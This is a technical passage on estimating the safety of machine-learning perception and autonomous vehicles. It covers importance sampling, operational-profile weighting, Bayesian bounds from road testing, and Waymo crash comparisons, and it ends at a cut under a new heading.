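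Importance sampling makes the dangerous events more common in the simulation, then corrects for the change. In the example with network A, the aircraft leaves the runway within two steps if a crosswind pushes it to the edge (10 per cent) and the network then misreads its position (1 per cent). The true probability is 0.001. An engineer can raise both probabilities to 50 per cent, so that about 250 of 1,000 runs end off the runway, and count each of those runs with a reduced weight:

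Weight = (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.50 × 0.50) = 0.004

Estimate = 250 × 0.004 / 1,000 = 0.001

The typical error of this estimate is about 5 per cent. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the engineer would expect to see a single violation.

Another method, called splitting, breaks a rare event into less rare stages. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 runs drift more than 2 m from the centreline. The engineer saves the state of each of those runs as it passes 2 m and starts 1,000 new runs from the saved states. Of these, 4 per cent drift beyond 4 m. Of another 1,000 runs started from there, 5 per cent leave the runway. The estimated chance of leaving the runway is 0.05 × 0.04 × 0.05, or 1 in 10,000, from 3,000 runs. In 3,000 ordinary runs, the aircraft would probably never leave the runway. The simulator must be able to save and restore its state, and random events must occur after each restart so that the new runs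 differ.

He and Schumann use a related idea to reduce the number of runs. Their tool learns an estimate of the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions and chooses new tests near it. This produces a map of dangerous conditions. Turning that map into a probability requires knowing how often each condition occurs in service.

Rare-event methods can also give a precise answer that is wrong. If the engineer makes crosswinds and misreadings more common in the simulator but does not model brake failures, the estimate will leave out every accident that a brake failure would cause, however many runs the engineer adds.

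## Adjusting failure estimates to the conditions of use

A failure rate measured on a test set applies only to that set's mix of conditions, which rarely matches the mix on the road. A developer can correct for this by measuring the failure rate in each condition and weighting those rates by the operational profile, which is how often each condition occurs in use.

### One detector, three failure rates

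Suppose a detector fails on 0.01 per cent of normal images and 1 per cent of images taken facing a low sun.

Failure rate = share of normal images × 0.01% + share of low-sun images × 1%

| Mix of images | Low-sun share | Failure rate | Failures due to low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-and-half test set | 50% | 0.505% | 99% |
| Typical year of use | 2% | 0.03% | 67% |
| Winter | 10% | 0.11% | 92% |

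The winter rate is nearly four times the rate for the whole year, with the same model. A developer who quoted the test set's 0.505 per cent would overstate the yearly rate by a factor of 17.

The half-and-half test set is still a sensible design. It has 5,000 low-sun images, and the detector would fail on about 50 of them. A set of 10,000 images with the yearly mix would have only 200 low-sun images and about two failures, too few for a reliable estimate. The mistake is to average the half-and-half results without reweighting them to the yearly mix. The half-and-half set also has fewer normal images, and the expected number of failures among those 5,000 is only 0.5, so confirming the 0.01 per cent failure rate takes a much larger sample.

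The shares must also use the same unit as the failure rate. If the rate is per pedestrian, the developer needs the share of pedestrians whom the car meets in low sun, not the share of driving time. Suppose low sun accounts for 2 per cent of driving time but 8 per cent of encounters with pedestrians, because children walk home as the sun goes down. The failure rate is then 0.09 per cent, three times the rate calculated from driving time.

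### Dividing the inputs into cells

Two conditions are easy to weight by hand, but a camera operates in many conditions that blend into one another. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, therefore divide the possible inputs into small cells. (This is a different team from the one that compared coverage with robustness.) Testing against an operational profile was already established practice for conventional software, but Dong and Huang's team knew of only two earlier studies that had done it for trained models.

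Their measure is the probability of misclassification per input, meaning the chance that the model gets the next input in real use wrong:

Probability of misclassification = sum over cells of (chance that the input falls in the cell × chance that the model gets it wrong there)

They demonstrate the method on a challenge set by Siemens Mobility, in which each input is a point in a square and belongs to one of two classes. The points could stand for red and green traffic lights. The method has four steps:

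1. Choose the cell size. Points of different classes should never be closer together than some minimum distance, so a small enough cell should have only one right answer. From the gaps in the data, the researchers arrived at a grid of 250 × 250 cells.
2. Estimate how often inputs fall in each cell. Kernel density estimation puts a smooth bump on every recorded point and adds the bumps together. The height of the total at a cell's centre, times the cell's area, gives the cell's share of use. Repeating this on resampled data shows how uncertain the share is.
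3. Estimate how often the model errs in each cell, by giving it random points from the cell and counting the wrong answers. If the cell contains labelled data, its label is the right answer. If it contains conflicting labels, the researchers cautiously count the model as always wrong there. If it is empty, they take the model's own most frequent answer as right.
4. Add up the cells and their uncertainties.

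The fourth step treats the estimates as independent, and gives each cell this variance:

Variance = error² × variance of share + share² × variance of error + product of the two variances

For example, suppose a cell has a share of 0.2 per cent (standard error 0.05 points) and an error rate of 10 per cent (standard error 3 points). It contributes 0.020 per cent to the total, with a standard error of 0.008 points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the error rate, but even if the error rate were known exactly, the uncertain share would leave a standard error of 0.005 points.

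In the Siemens example, the model got 1.80 per cent of test points wrong. The average error rate over all cells, weighted equally, was 0.30 per cent. Weighting the cells by use raised it to 0.49 per cent, because the model errs mostly near the boundary between the classes, in the middle of the square, where inputs are most frequent.

The gap between 1.80 and 0.49 per cent needs more explanation. If the test points have the same mix as real use, as the second step assumes for the data, the test error should estimate the probability of misclassification. Dong and colleagues take the low average over cells as a sign that the model is robust. Two of their approximations could also lower the result. When the model gives the same wrong answer throughout an empty cell, the method counts the model as always right there. The bumps are also about 50 cells wide, which shifts some of the weight away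 from the crowded middle, where the errors are.

The paper's uncertainty figures are also inconsistent. It gives a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5 per cent upper bound of 0.4899 per cent, barely above the estimate of 0.4891 per cent. By the paper's own formula, the bound is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of the variance, or about 0.88 per cent. The published bound would be correct only if the figure printed as the variance is the standard deviation. An assessor should establish whether the figure is a variance or a standard deviation before using the bound.

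### From points to camera images

A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers. Splitting the range of each number in two would produce 2^196,608 cells, far too many to test or even list. For images, Dong and colleagues therefore train a second network to compress each image into a few numbers (8 for their underwater vehicle) and estimate the operational profile from those. They treat a small region around each reconstructed image as a cell, test a random selection of these cells, and average the errors, weighting each cell by how often it is expected to occur in use.

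They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to make it fail:

| Images | Training | Test error | Probability of misclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| Handwritten digits | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

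For the photographs, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the probability of misclassification by more than two thirds. That probability includes errors on randomly altered copies of each image, on which the ordinary model performed badly. Which model is better in service depends on whether a real camera produces such alterations. The method assumes that every alteration within a cell is equally likely, so if most real images are less altered than this implies, the estimate of 31.5 per cent is too high.

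The researchers also applied the method to two vehicles. One was a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank and has to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and its own docking cage. The other was a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Both used the same type of detector, scored here by mean average precision on test images:

| Vehicle | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Hardest-hit object after adversarial training |
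|---|---|---|---|
| Underwater | 0.917 | 0.854 | Docking cage, from 0.911 to 0.715 |
| Ground | 0.988 | 0.801 | One-way sign, from 0.990 to 0.520 |

Adversarial training made the underwater detector more reliable by the new measure, although its precision fell. For the ground robot, precision fell so much that Dong and colleagues warn that such training can reduce reliability. Weighting by use made little difference underwater, because the estimated profile was fairly flat.

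Neither result is a probability of harm, so the researchers enter the misclassification probability into a fault tree, a diagram used to calculate the probability of a hazard from the probabilities of component failures. In the underwater case, one branch leads from misclassifying an object to coming too close to it. They count only the first image of each object as an input, because later images of the same object are not independent of the first.

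### What makes the profile hard to estimate

Dong and colleagues list learning the profile from sparse, high-dimensional data as one of the unsolved problems. Their second step needs data that matches the proportions found in real use, but developers usually collect balanced sets so that the model learns every class. Dong and colleagues suggest reweighting the data using expert knowledge or records from similar products. Developers can estimate a profile from unlabelled images, so the task is easier for a car company with millions of kilometres of recordings than for the maker of a new underwater robot.

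The list also includes finding the right answer for unlabelled cells, knowing how inputs vary within a cell, measuring very rare errors, and choosing which cells to test when there is time for only a few. The researchers think that dealing with regions where the model is worse than random guessing requires new ways to detect them or more inputs labelled by people.

The confidence interval in the version for images leaves out much of this uncertainty. It accounts for testing only some of the cells, but treats the profile and the error rate in each tested cell as exact. In the low-sun example, this would be like treating the 2 per cent low-sun share as certain. Testing more cells would narrow the interval without correcting a wrong profile.

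### Inferring the mix from alarms

A profile from the design stage can go out of date, so some methods update it while the system is in use. *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues, 2025) uses an event tree, a branching diagram that gives each outcome a probability. The first branch depends on whether the input has shifted, meaning it comes from different conditions than the training data, and the next depends on whether the model is correct. The model's overall accuracy is the average of its accuracy on familiar and shifted inputs, weighted by how common each is.

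Nobody labels inputs as shifted during operation, so the method relies on a detector of out-of-distribution inputs. The share of alarms is not the share of shifted inputs, because the detector makes errors in both directions, but a standard correction allows for this:

Share of shifted inputs = (alarm rate − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

Suppose the car has a monitor that flags 90 per cent of low-sun images and 5 per cent of normal ones. If it flags 13.5 per cent of this month's images, the low-sun share is (13.5 − 5) / (90 − 5) = 10 per cent, and the estimated failure rate is 0.11 per cent. The developer needs no new labels for this estimate, provided the failure rate in each condition has not changed.

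The correction is sensitive to errors in the monitor's rates. If wet roads raise its false positive rate to 7 per cent and nobody notices, a true low-sun share of 2 per cent will be estimated as 4.3 per cent. The estimate is also noisy when there are few images. With 100 independent images and a true share of 2 per cent, the standard error is about 3 percentage points. A longer record reduces this noise but is slower to show that conditions have changed.

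Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues tested the method on four collections of photographs and a set of medical images, mixing in shifted images at different rates. On photographs from automatic cameras, the model was right 91 per cent of the time at familiar locations and 31 per cent at new ones. A fixed estimate of 91 per cent would therefore be 30 points too high if half the images came from new locations. The method's estimates were typically within 1 to 10 percentage points of the true accuracy, and when shifts were common they were often ten times closer than the fixed estimate. When shifts were rare, the method was usually no better than the fixed estimate.

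An error of 1 percentage point is more than 30 times the low-sun detector's failure rate, so these results do not show that the method could distinguish a failure rate of 0.03 per cent from one of 0.11 per cent. A developer of a very reliable detector could still use the alarms to track the mix of conditions, while measuring the failure rates separately on large labelled data sets.

Another weakness is that "shifted" is a single category. The medical model, which found growths in images of the bowel, was right on 87 per cent of familiar images, but on 71, 74 and 33 per cent of images in three unfamiliar collections. No single accuracy for shifted images would fit all three. A car's accuracy could differ just as much between low sun, snow and a dirty lens, so each condition may need its own branch.

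The tree can also include a cost for each outcome. In the medical example, the researchers compared the model with having a clinician check every case. Without a shift detector, the model became the more expensive choice once about 40 per cent of images had shifted. A detector that called in the clinician after an alarm raised that threshold to about 90 per cent. A vehicle operator could set a limit in the same way. If the low-sun detector's failure rate must not exceed 0.05 per cent, the car has to change how it operates once low sun makes up more than about 4 per cent of images.

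### A separate record for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) keeps a separate count of successes and failures for every combination of conditions, such as rain at night. When the conditions are uncertain, it divides each success or failure among the possible combinations in proportion to their probability. For example, if the system estimates an 80 per cent probability of rain, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

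Each record starts with the equivalent of one success and one failure, so that a few early results do not produce an extreme estimate:

Estimated success rate = (successes + 1) / (observations + 2)

Uncertainty = 2 / (observations + 2)

The researchers tried this on a detector of people in BDD100K, a public collection of driving images:

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated recall | Uncertainty |
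|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall recall of 65.3 per cent barely reflects performance in fog at dawn or dusk, because the 22 people encountered in those conditions are less than 0.1 per cent of the total. With so few cases, the true recall there could plausibly be from about 10 to 44 per cent. That range is enough to justify collecting more foggy images, or keeping the car off the road in fog until more are available. If 10 per cent of the encounters on a route were in such fog, overall recall would fall to about 61 per cent.

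Recombining the results for each situation, weighted by how often it occurred, gave the same 65.3 per cent but with 21 times the uncertainty. By the formula above, that is the uncertainty of about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650. Herd and colleagues think the narrower pooled estimate may be overconfident, because it does not show how little evidence there is for some situations. The wider estimate is more cautious, but they did not check whether its uncertainty is the right size. The method also counts every person as an independent trial, although a detector may miss several people in one image for the same reason.

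Labelling errors can also distort estimates based on small records. If 1 per cent of the people in the clear daytime images were wrongly recorded as being in fog at dawn or dusk, estimated recall in that fog would rise from 25 to about 51 per cent. The researchers found the same pattern when they deliberately moved evidence between situations. Measuring conditions instead of judging them by eye can reduce such errors. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) define the conditions for a self-parking car numerically. Their worst fog category, for example, means visibility below 60 metres. They then use live measurements to update confidence in the car's detector.

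More detailed situations describe performance better but leave less evidence for each. Ten conditions with three values each would give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the test above. CUBICS also gives old and new evidence equal weight, so its estimates would change slowly if a detector deteriorated. Like scenario coverage, it leaves out any condition that nobody listed.

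### The worst loss among many inputs

An average weighted by use, like expected harm, can be low even if a rare failure would be disastrous. Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argues that the average is the wrong target because one serious incident can destroy trust in a model. He proposes the expected maximum risk, which is the average of the worst loss among a given number of inputs. It depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and how many inputs the system processes.

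In this invented example, 1 per cent of inputs cause an ordinary error with a loss of 1. One input in 100,000 is unfamiliar and causes a failure with a loss of 100. The average loss is 0.011 per input, and the unfamiliar inputs account for about a tenth of it.

| Inputs processed | Chance of at least one unfamiliar input | Average loss per input | Expected worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.011 | 2 |
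| 100,000 | 63% | 0.011 | 64 |
| 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.011 | 100 |

A developer who looked only at the average would work on the ordinary errors. That is reasonable for a short trial, but a camera that takes ten images a second produces a million in 28 hours of driving, and by then a failure with a loss of 100 is almost certain. Vasiliuk also identifies cases in which developers don't need to detect unfamiliar inputs and should work on reducing errors on familiar ones instead. On popular image benchmarks, he found that errors on familiar inputs often made up most of the risk.

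The expected maximum also has a limitation, because it can stay the same when failures become more common. After a million inputs it is 100 in this example, and it would still be 100 if unfamiliar inputs were ten times as common and caused a hundred such failures instead of ten. When each failure could injure someone, the number of failures matters as well as the size of the worst one, so a developer should report both measures and the number of inputs over which the maximum is calculated.

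### Questions about the profile

An assessor should first ask where the profile came from. Logs from the intended routes are better evidence than the proportions in a training set, but a log from May to August provides little evidence about low winter sun. Logs may also leave out the times when a human driver took over because conditions were bad. The car's own behaviour can also change the profile, because operation is a closed loop. For example, a car that brakes later encounters more pedestrians at close range.

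The next question is how uncertain the shares are. Low sun comes in spells, so 10,000 images from three sunny evenings are closer to three observations than to 10,000. The failure rates within each condition are uncertain as well. If the low-sun rate of 1 per cent comes from 10 failures in 1,000 independent images, its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 1.8 per cent. The table combines that range with different low-sun shares, keeping the failure rate on normal images at 0.01 per cent:

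| Low-sun share | Low-sun failure rate 0.5% | 1% | 1.8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015% | 0.020% | 0.028% |
| 2% | 0.020% | 0.030% | 0.046% |
| 4% | 0.030% | 0.050% | 0.082% |
| 10% | 0.059% | 0.109% | 0.189% |

The assessor can then ask which changes are plausible during the system's life, such as a new route, later operating hours or sale in a country farther north, and where each would fall in such a table. The assessor can do this only if the developer reports the failure rate for each condition as well as the total. Those rates also limit the possible total when the profile is unknown, because any mix of these two conditions has a failure rate between 0.01 and 1 per cent.

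An adjusted estimate can later be the starting point for statistics from road tests, but only if the tests and the estimate are based on the same profile. The operator can also change the profile, for example by keeping the car parked whenever the sun is low. The car's failure rate would then be 0.01 per cent all year, but it would do about a tenth less driving in winter.

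## Bounding the accident rate from testing and service

Converting an adjusted failure rate into an accident rate requires a model of how failures lead to harm. An operator can avoid needing that model by driving the finished vehicle and counting its accidents. The count includes accidents from every cause, from the detector to the brakes, but accidents are so rare that the operator must drive a great deal to learn much from the count.

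### Thirty million kilometres without an accident

Suppose a developer claims that a car has fewer than one accident per 10 million km, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per km. If the true rate is r per km and each kilometre is independent of the others, the chance of driving n km without an accident is:

Chance of no accident = (1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

This chance falls to 5 per cent when rn equals ln 20, which is about 3. The distance needed is therefore:

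Distance = 3 / claimed rate = 3 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million km

A car that did not meet the claim would have at most a 5 per cent chance of covering that distance without an accident. Statisticians call this 95 per cent confidence. The probability that the car meets the claim need not be 95 per cent, because it also depends on how probable the claim was before the test.

An accident during the test makes the claim harder to support but does not rule it out. The chance of at most one accident is e^(−rn) × (1 + rn), which falls to 5 per cent when rn is 4.74. The same method gives the distance for any number of accidents:

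| Accidents in the test | Distance needed | Accidents per 10 million km in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 million km | 0 |
| 1 | 47 million km | 0.21 |
| 2 | 63 million km | 0.32 |
| 3 | 78 million km | 0.39 |
| 10 | 170 million km | 0.59 |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose the developer plans for 30 million km, has one accident, and then extends the test to 47 million. A car whose accident rate is exactly at the limit can now pass with no accidents in 30 million km or with one in 47 million, so its chance of passing is 7.6 per cent instead of 5.

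A car also needs an accident rate well below the claimed one to have a good chance of passing the 30 million km test. With half the claimed rate, it has a 22 per cent chance, and with a tenth, 74 per cent. The driverless shuttle whose false alarms came in bursts had a calculated rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ injuries per km. The operator would need 6 million km without an injury to show that this rate is below the 5 × 10⁻⁷ the shuttle had without its monitor. At the calculated rate, the chance of covering that distance without an injury is only 41 per cent.

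The formula assumes that the accident rate stays constant and that the test has the same operational profile as real use.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock applied this formula to American roads in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, those roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an automated car is at least that safe, a developer would need 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles (440 million km), without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

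They also asked how far the cars would have to drive if accidents did occur, and repeated the calculations for injuries and crashes:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than this, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure such a rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
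| Show that a car 20% better than humans is better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The second row follows from the relative error, which is about 1.96/√x for x events, so an error of 20 per cent requires 96 deaths. The mileage in the third row gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be only 50 per cent.

Small improvements are the hardest to demonstrate. A car 5 per cent better than human drivers would have to be driven 215 billion miles to show the improvement from deaths alone. The human rate may also change during such a long test. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013.

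Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove by test driving alone that their cars were safe enough before selling them. This conclusion is strongest for deaths. A few million miles can be enough to show that a car's injury rate is acceptable if the car is much safer than a human driver, and many robots need far less testing. For example, to show that a warehouse robot injures someone less than once per 10,000 hours, an operator needs 30,000 hours without an injury. Fifty robots working 20 hours a day would reach that total in a month.

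### What an assessor believes before the test

The 275 million miles are calculated without using anything an assessor already knows, such as whether the car has a simple, well-verified backup system that can stop it. Bayesian inference can include such knowledge. It starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible accident rates, and updates it with the test results. But few assessors could justify a complete prior, and when a test has few or no accidents, the result depends heavily on the details of the prior they choose.

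Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, proposed a version of conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this problem. The assessor states only three things:

- a goal for the accident rate, such as 100 times better than human drivers
- the confidence, before road testing, that the car meets the goal
- the lowest rate that is physically possible, given failures such as a burst tyre

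Many priors are consistent with these statements. The method finds the one that least supports the developer's claim, so no hidden assumption can make the result too optimistic.

Suppose the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal, and the test has no deaths. A clean record supports low rates more than high ones. The worst prior therefore puts the whole 90 per cent at the goal itself, the highest rate that still meets it. It puts the other 10 per cent just above the claimed limit, where an unacceptable car is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. If θ is the prior confidence, g the goal, p the claimed limit and n the distance:

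Confidence after the test = θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For this to reach 95 per cent:

Distance = ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − g)

With the human death rate as the limit and a goal 100 times lower, the formula gives these distances. The figures for 10 and 90 per cent are the paper's own examples.

| Prior confidence that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
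| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 94% | 18 million |
| 95% | 0 |

The method therefore needs fewer miles than RAND's when the assessor starts at least about 50 per cent confident, and more when the assessor starts less confident. In the last row the developer does not need to test, because the assessor already has the required confidence. Even in the 90 per cent row, most of the final confidence comes from the prior.

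The number of miles needed also depends on the gap between the goal and the claimed limit. At 90 per cent prior confidence, the method needs more miles than RAND's if the claimed limit is less than about a third above the goal. The method can never support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about rates below the goal beyond the physical minimum.

Ninety per cent confidence that an untested car is 100 times safer than a human driver is a strong belief. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that it could be based on a backup system without machine learning, the record of similar systems, or simulation. They leave open how to justify beliefs strong enough for road vehicles. The method is easier to apply to machines with looser requirements, such as farm vehicles. For example, an assessor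 who starts out 90 per cent confident that a machine meets a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles needs about 830 miles without a failure to support a claim of one per 1,000. The classical formula requires 3,000.

### When someone dies during the test

After a death, the worst prior now puts the 90 per cent probability at the lowest possible rate, because a death is least likely at that rate. Zhao and colleagues set this rate at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. Their formula then requires about 1.56 billion miles to show that the car is as safe as a human driver, up from 69 million. The classical requirement rises only from 275 million to 435 million miles.

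Most of this increase depends on the physical minimum, which nobody can measure. A rate of 10⁻¹⁵ means one death per 10¹⁵ miles, which is more than Americans drive in 300 years. If the assessor chose 10⁻¹² instead, the required distance would fall from 1.56 billion to about 920 million miles.

The paper compares several methods for two other claims, with 43 deaths and with one:

| Method | 43 deaths, claim of 0.872 per 100 million miles | 1 death, claim of 0.412 per 100 million miles |
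|---|---|---|
| Classical | 4.97 billion miles | 0.243 billion |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 6.40 billion | 1.15 billion |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior (more weight on very low rates) | 6.33 billion | 0.948 billion |
| Conservative Bayesian, 90% prior confidence | 78.9 billion | 3.88 billion |

The "classical" row is not comparable with the others. Its figures match RAND's test for showing that a car is better than human drivers, whose rate is 1.09, rather than a test for showing that the rate is below 0.872 or 0.412. For the claim with one death, the classical bound is 4.74 / (4.12 × 10⁻⁹), or 1.15 billion miles, the same as in the second row. The conservative method therefore needs about 3.4 times as many miles as the classical one for that claim, not 16 times as the table implies.

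An assessor also has to find the worst-case prior separately for each question, because the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit is not the one that gives the highest average accident rate. Zhao and colleagues show that using one in place of the other makes the result too optimistic.

### Waymo's 271 million driverless miles

When RAND published its report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Its successor, Waymo, runs a taxi service with no driver in the car. Waymo reports 271.3 million driverless miles (437 million km) through June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

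| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and official mileage figures. Waymo adjusts it in several ways:

- It includes only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways, which the comparison does not cover.
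- It gives more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because busy districts have more crashes.
- It counts vehicles in crashes instead of crashes. A crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's cars with a count of crashes would make them look nearly twice as dangerous.
- It raises the human rate for injury crashes, because people do not report about 32 per cent of them to the police.

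The last adjustment is the easiest to check. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74 per cent, so the main result does not depend on it.

Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, compared with 1,024 for human drivers over the same distance. If the human crash rate is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction is about 79 to 85 per cent. For crashes causing serious injury or death, the figures imply 3, compared with 58 for human drivers, with a wider interval of about 85 to 99 per cent. These intervals account for chance but not for errors in the human crash rate. For example, crash rates are higher late at night, but Waymo cannot adjust for time of day because the mileage data do not show when people drive.

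The overall figure also depends on the mix of cities. Waymo's rate of injury crashes varies less than the human benchmark. Waymo's rate ranges from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, and the benchmark from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco but 65 per cent in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for 30 per cent of the miles but more than half of the crashes expected of human drivers, so an error in its benchmark would have a large effect on the overall figure.

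Some of Waymo's cars drive without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure. This probably explains little of the reduction in injuries, because the reduction in crashes that open an airbag is the same, and airbags open whether or not anyone is inside.

### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, has checked Waymo's record separately. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), there were 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68 per cent fewer than human drivers would have had. There were 81 per cent fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure.

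The results for individual cities were less consistent. The crash rate was 76 per cent lower in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where Waymo had driven little. The San Francisco reduction is far smaller than the 90 per cent that Waymo reports for injury crashes there, but the two studies cover different years, count different crashes and use different benchmarks.

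The institute analyzed the data independently but did not collect it. Companies write the crash reports, and the mileage comes from Waymo, which publishes it voluntarily. Other operators do not publish theirs, so nobody outside those companies can calculate their crash rates. Teoh and colleagues add that reading every report by hand will not be practical as fleets grow.

Their results also cover rear-end collisions, which needless stops can cause. Waymo's cars were hit from behind 40 per cent less often than cars with human drivers. They ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often, so being hit from behind makes up a larger share of a smaller total. In Waymo's data, front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of about 183 injury crashes. But Waymo's comparison excludes vehicles that were not hit, both for its own cars and for those with human drivers, so it would leave out a crash in which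 a Waymo car stopped suddenly and two other cars collided without touching it.

### What the miles can say about deaths

Waymo has now driven almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation, but that calculation requires a record without deaths. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately, on the grounds that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. They are included among the three or so crashes with a serious injury or death. The strongest claim that 271.3 million miles can support depends on how many of those three were fatal:

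| Fatal crashes | Upper limit at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 2.86 |

Even the lowest of these limits is not below the American death rate of 2013. That rate is only a rough comparison, because it counts people killed instead of vehicles in fatal crashes, and includes freeways and country roads. The true rate for Waymo's cars could be far below the limit, so the table does not show that they are as deadly as human drivers. A car with a fifth of the human death rate would have only a 55 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death.

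The fall in serious injuries is indirect evidence that deaths have fallen too, but the two need not fall equally. Waymo also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Simulation provides evidence without waiting for deaths, but the results depend on the simulator. They also cover only crashes that human drivers had, so they would not reveal a kind of fatal crash that only an automated car would cause.

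### New software and new cities

Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software releases, so the crash rate is an average that includes software no longer in use. The company points out that recent miles make up most of the total, and that it assesses each release separately before using it. But if the latest release were more dangerous, the average would rise only slowly.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much of an old version's record can count towards a new one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for the claim in the earlier example. The number of further miles needed depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse:

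| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles the old version needed. The assessor started with 90 per cent confidence that the old version met the goal. Combined with 80 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse, this guarantees only 70 per cent confidence that the new version meets the goal. With that 80 per cent confidence, a very long clean record for the old version can increase the mileage required, because it suggests that the old version is exceptionally safe but does not reduce the doubt that the new one is worse.

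The same calculation applies when a car moves to a new city. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo operates in 15 cities. Waymo's crash comparison covers only five, none of which has much snow, so the record provides no direct evidence about driving in snow.

An operator can monitor new versions more quickly by counting injury crashes, which are more common than deaths. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and changes its software every six weeks. Each version drives 24 million miles, in which there would be about 16 injury crashes at Waymo's average rate and about 90 at the human rate. That is enough miles to notice if a version has lost most of its advantage over human drivers, but far too few to draw conclusions about deaths.

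### Disengagements

Disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the automation, are much more common than accidents. California requires companies to report them during testing. Zhao and colleagues analysed 528 disengagements from 51 months of Waymo's tests, and estimated that by the end the car had an even chance of going 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next one. With so many events, it is easy to see a trend, which can help a company plan its testing.

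The disengagement rate is a misleading measure of safety because it depends on the driver as well as the car. A nervous driver may take over when nothing is wrong, and a dangerous moment goes unrecorded if nobody notices it. As the car improves, drivers may also trust it more and pay less attention, so disengagements could fall faster than the danger does. A company can also lower the rate by telling its drivers to intervene less often.

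A falling trend also cannot show that the latest software is safe. Suppose disengagements have halved after each of the last five updates. The sixth update could still introduce a serious fault, and the forecast would continue to predict improvement until the fault caused a disengagement. Disengagements are most useful when studied individually. Engineers can replay each one in simulation to see whether the car would have hit something, and correct the fault before it causes an accident.

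### Closed freeways and a clean crash record

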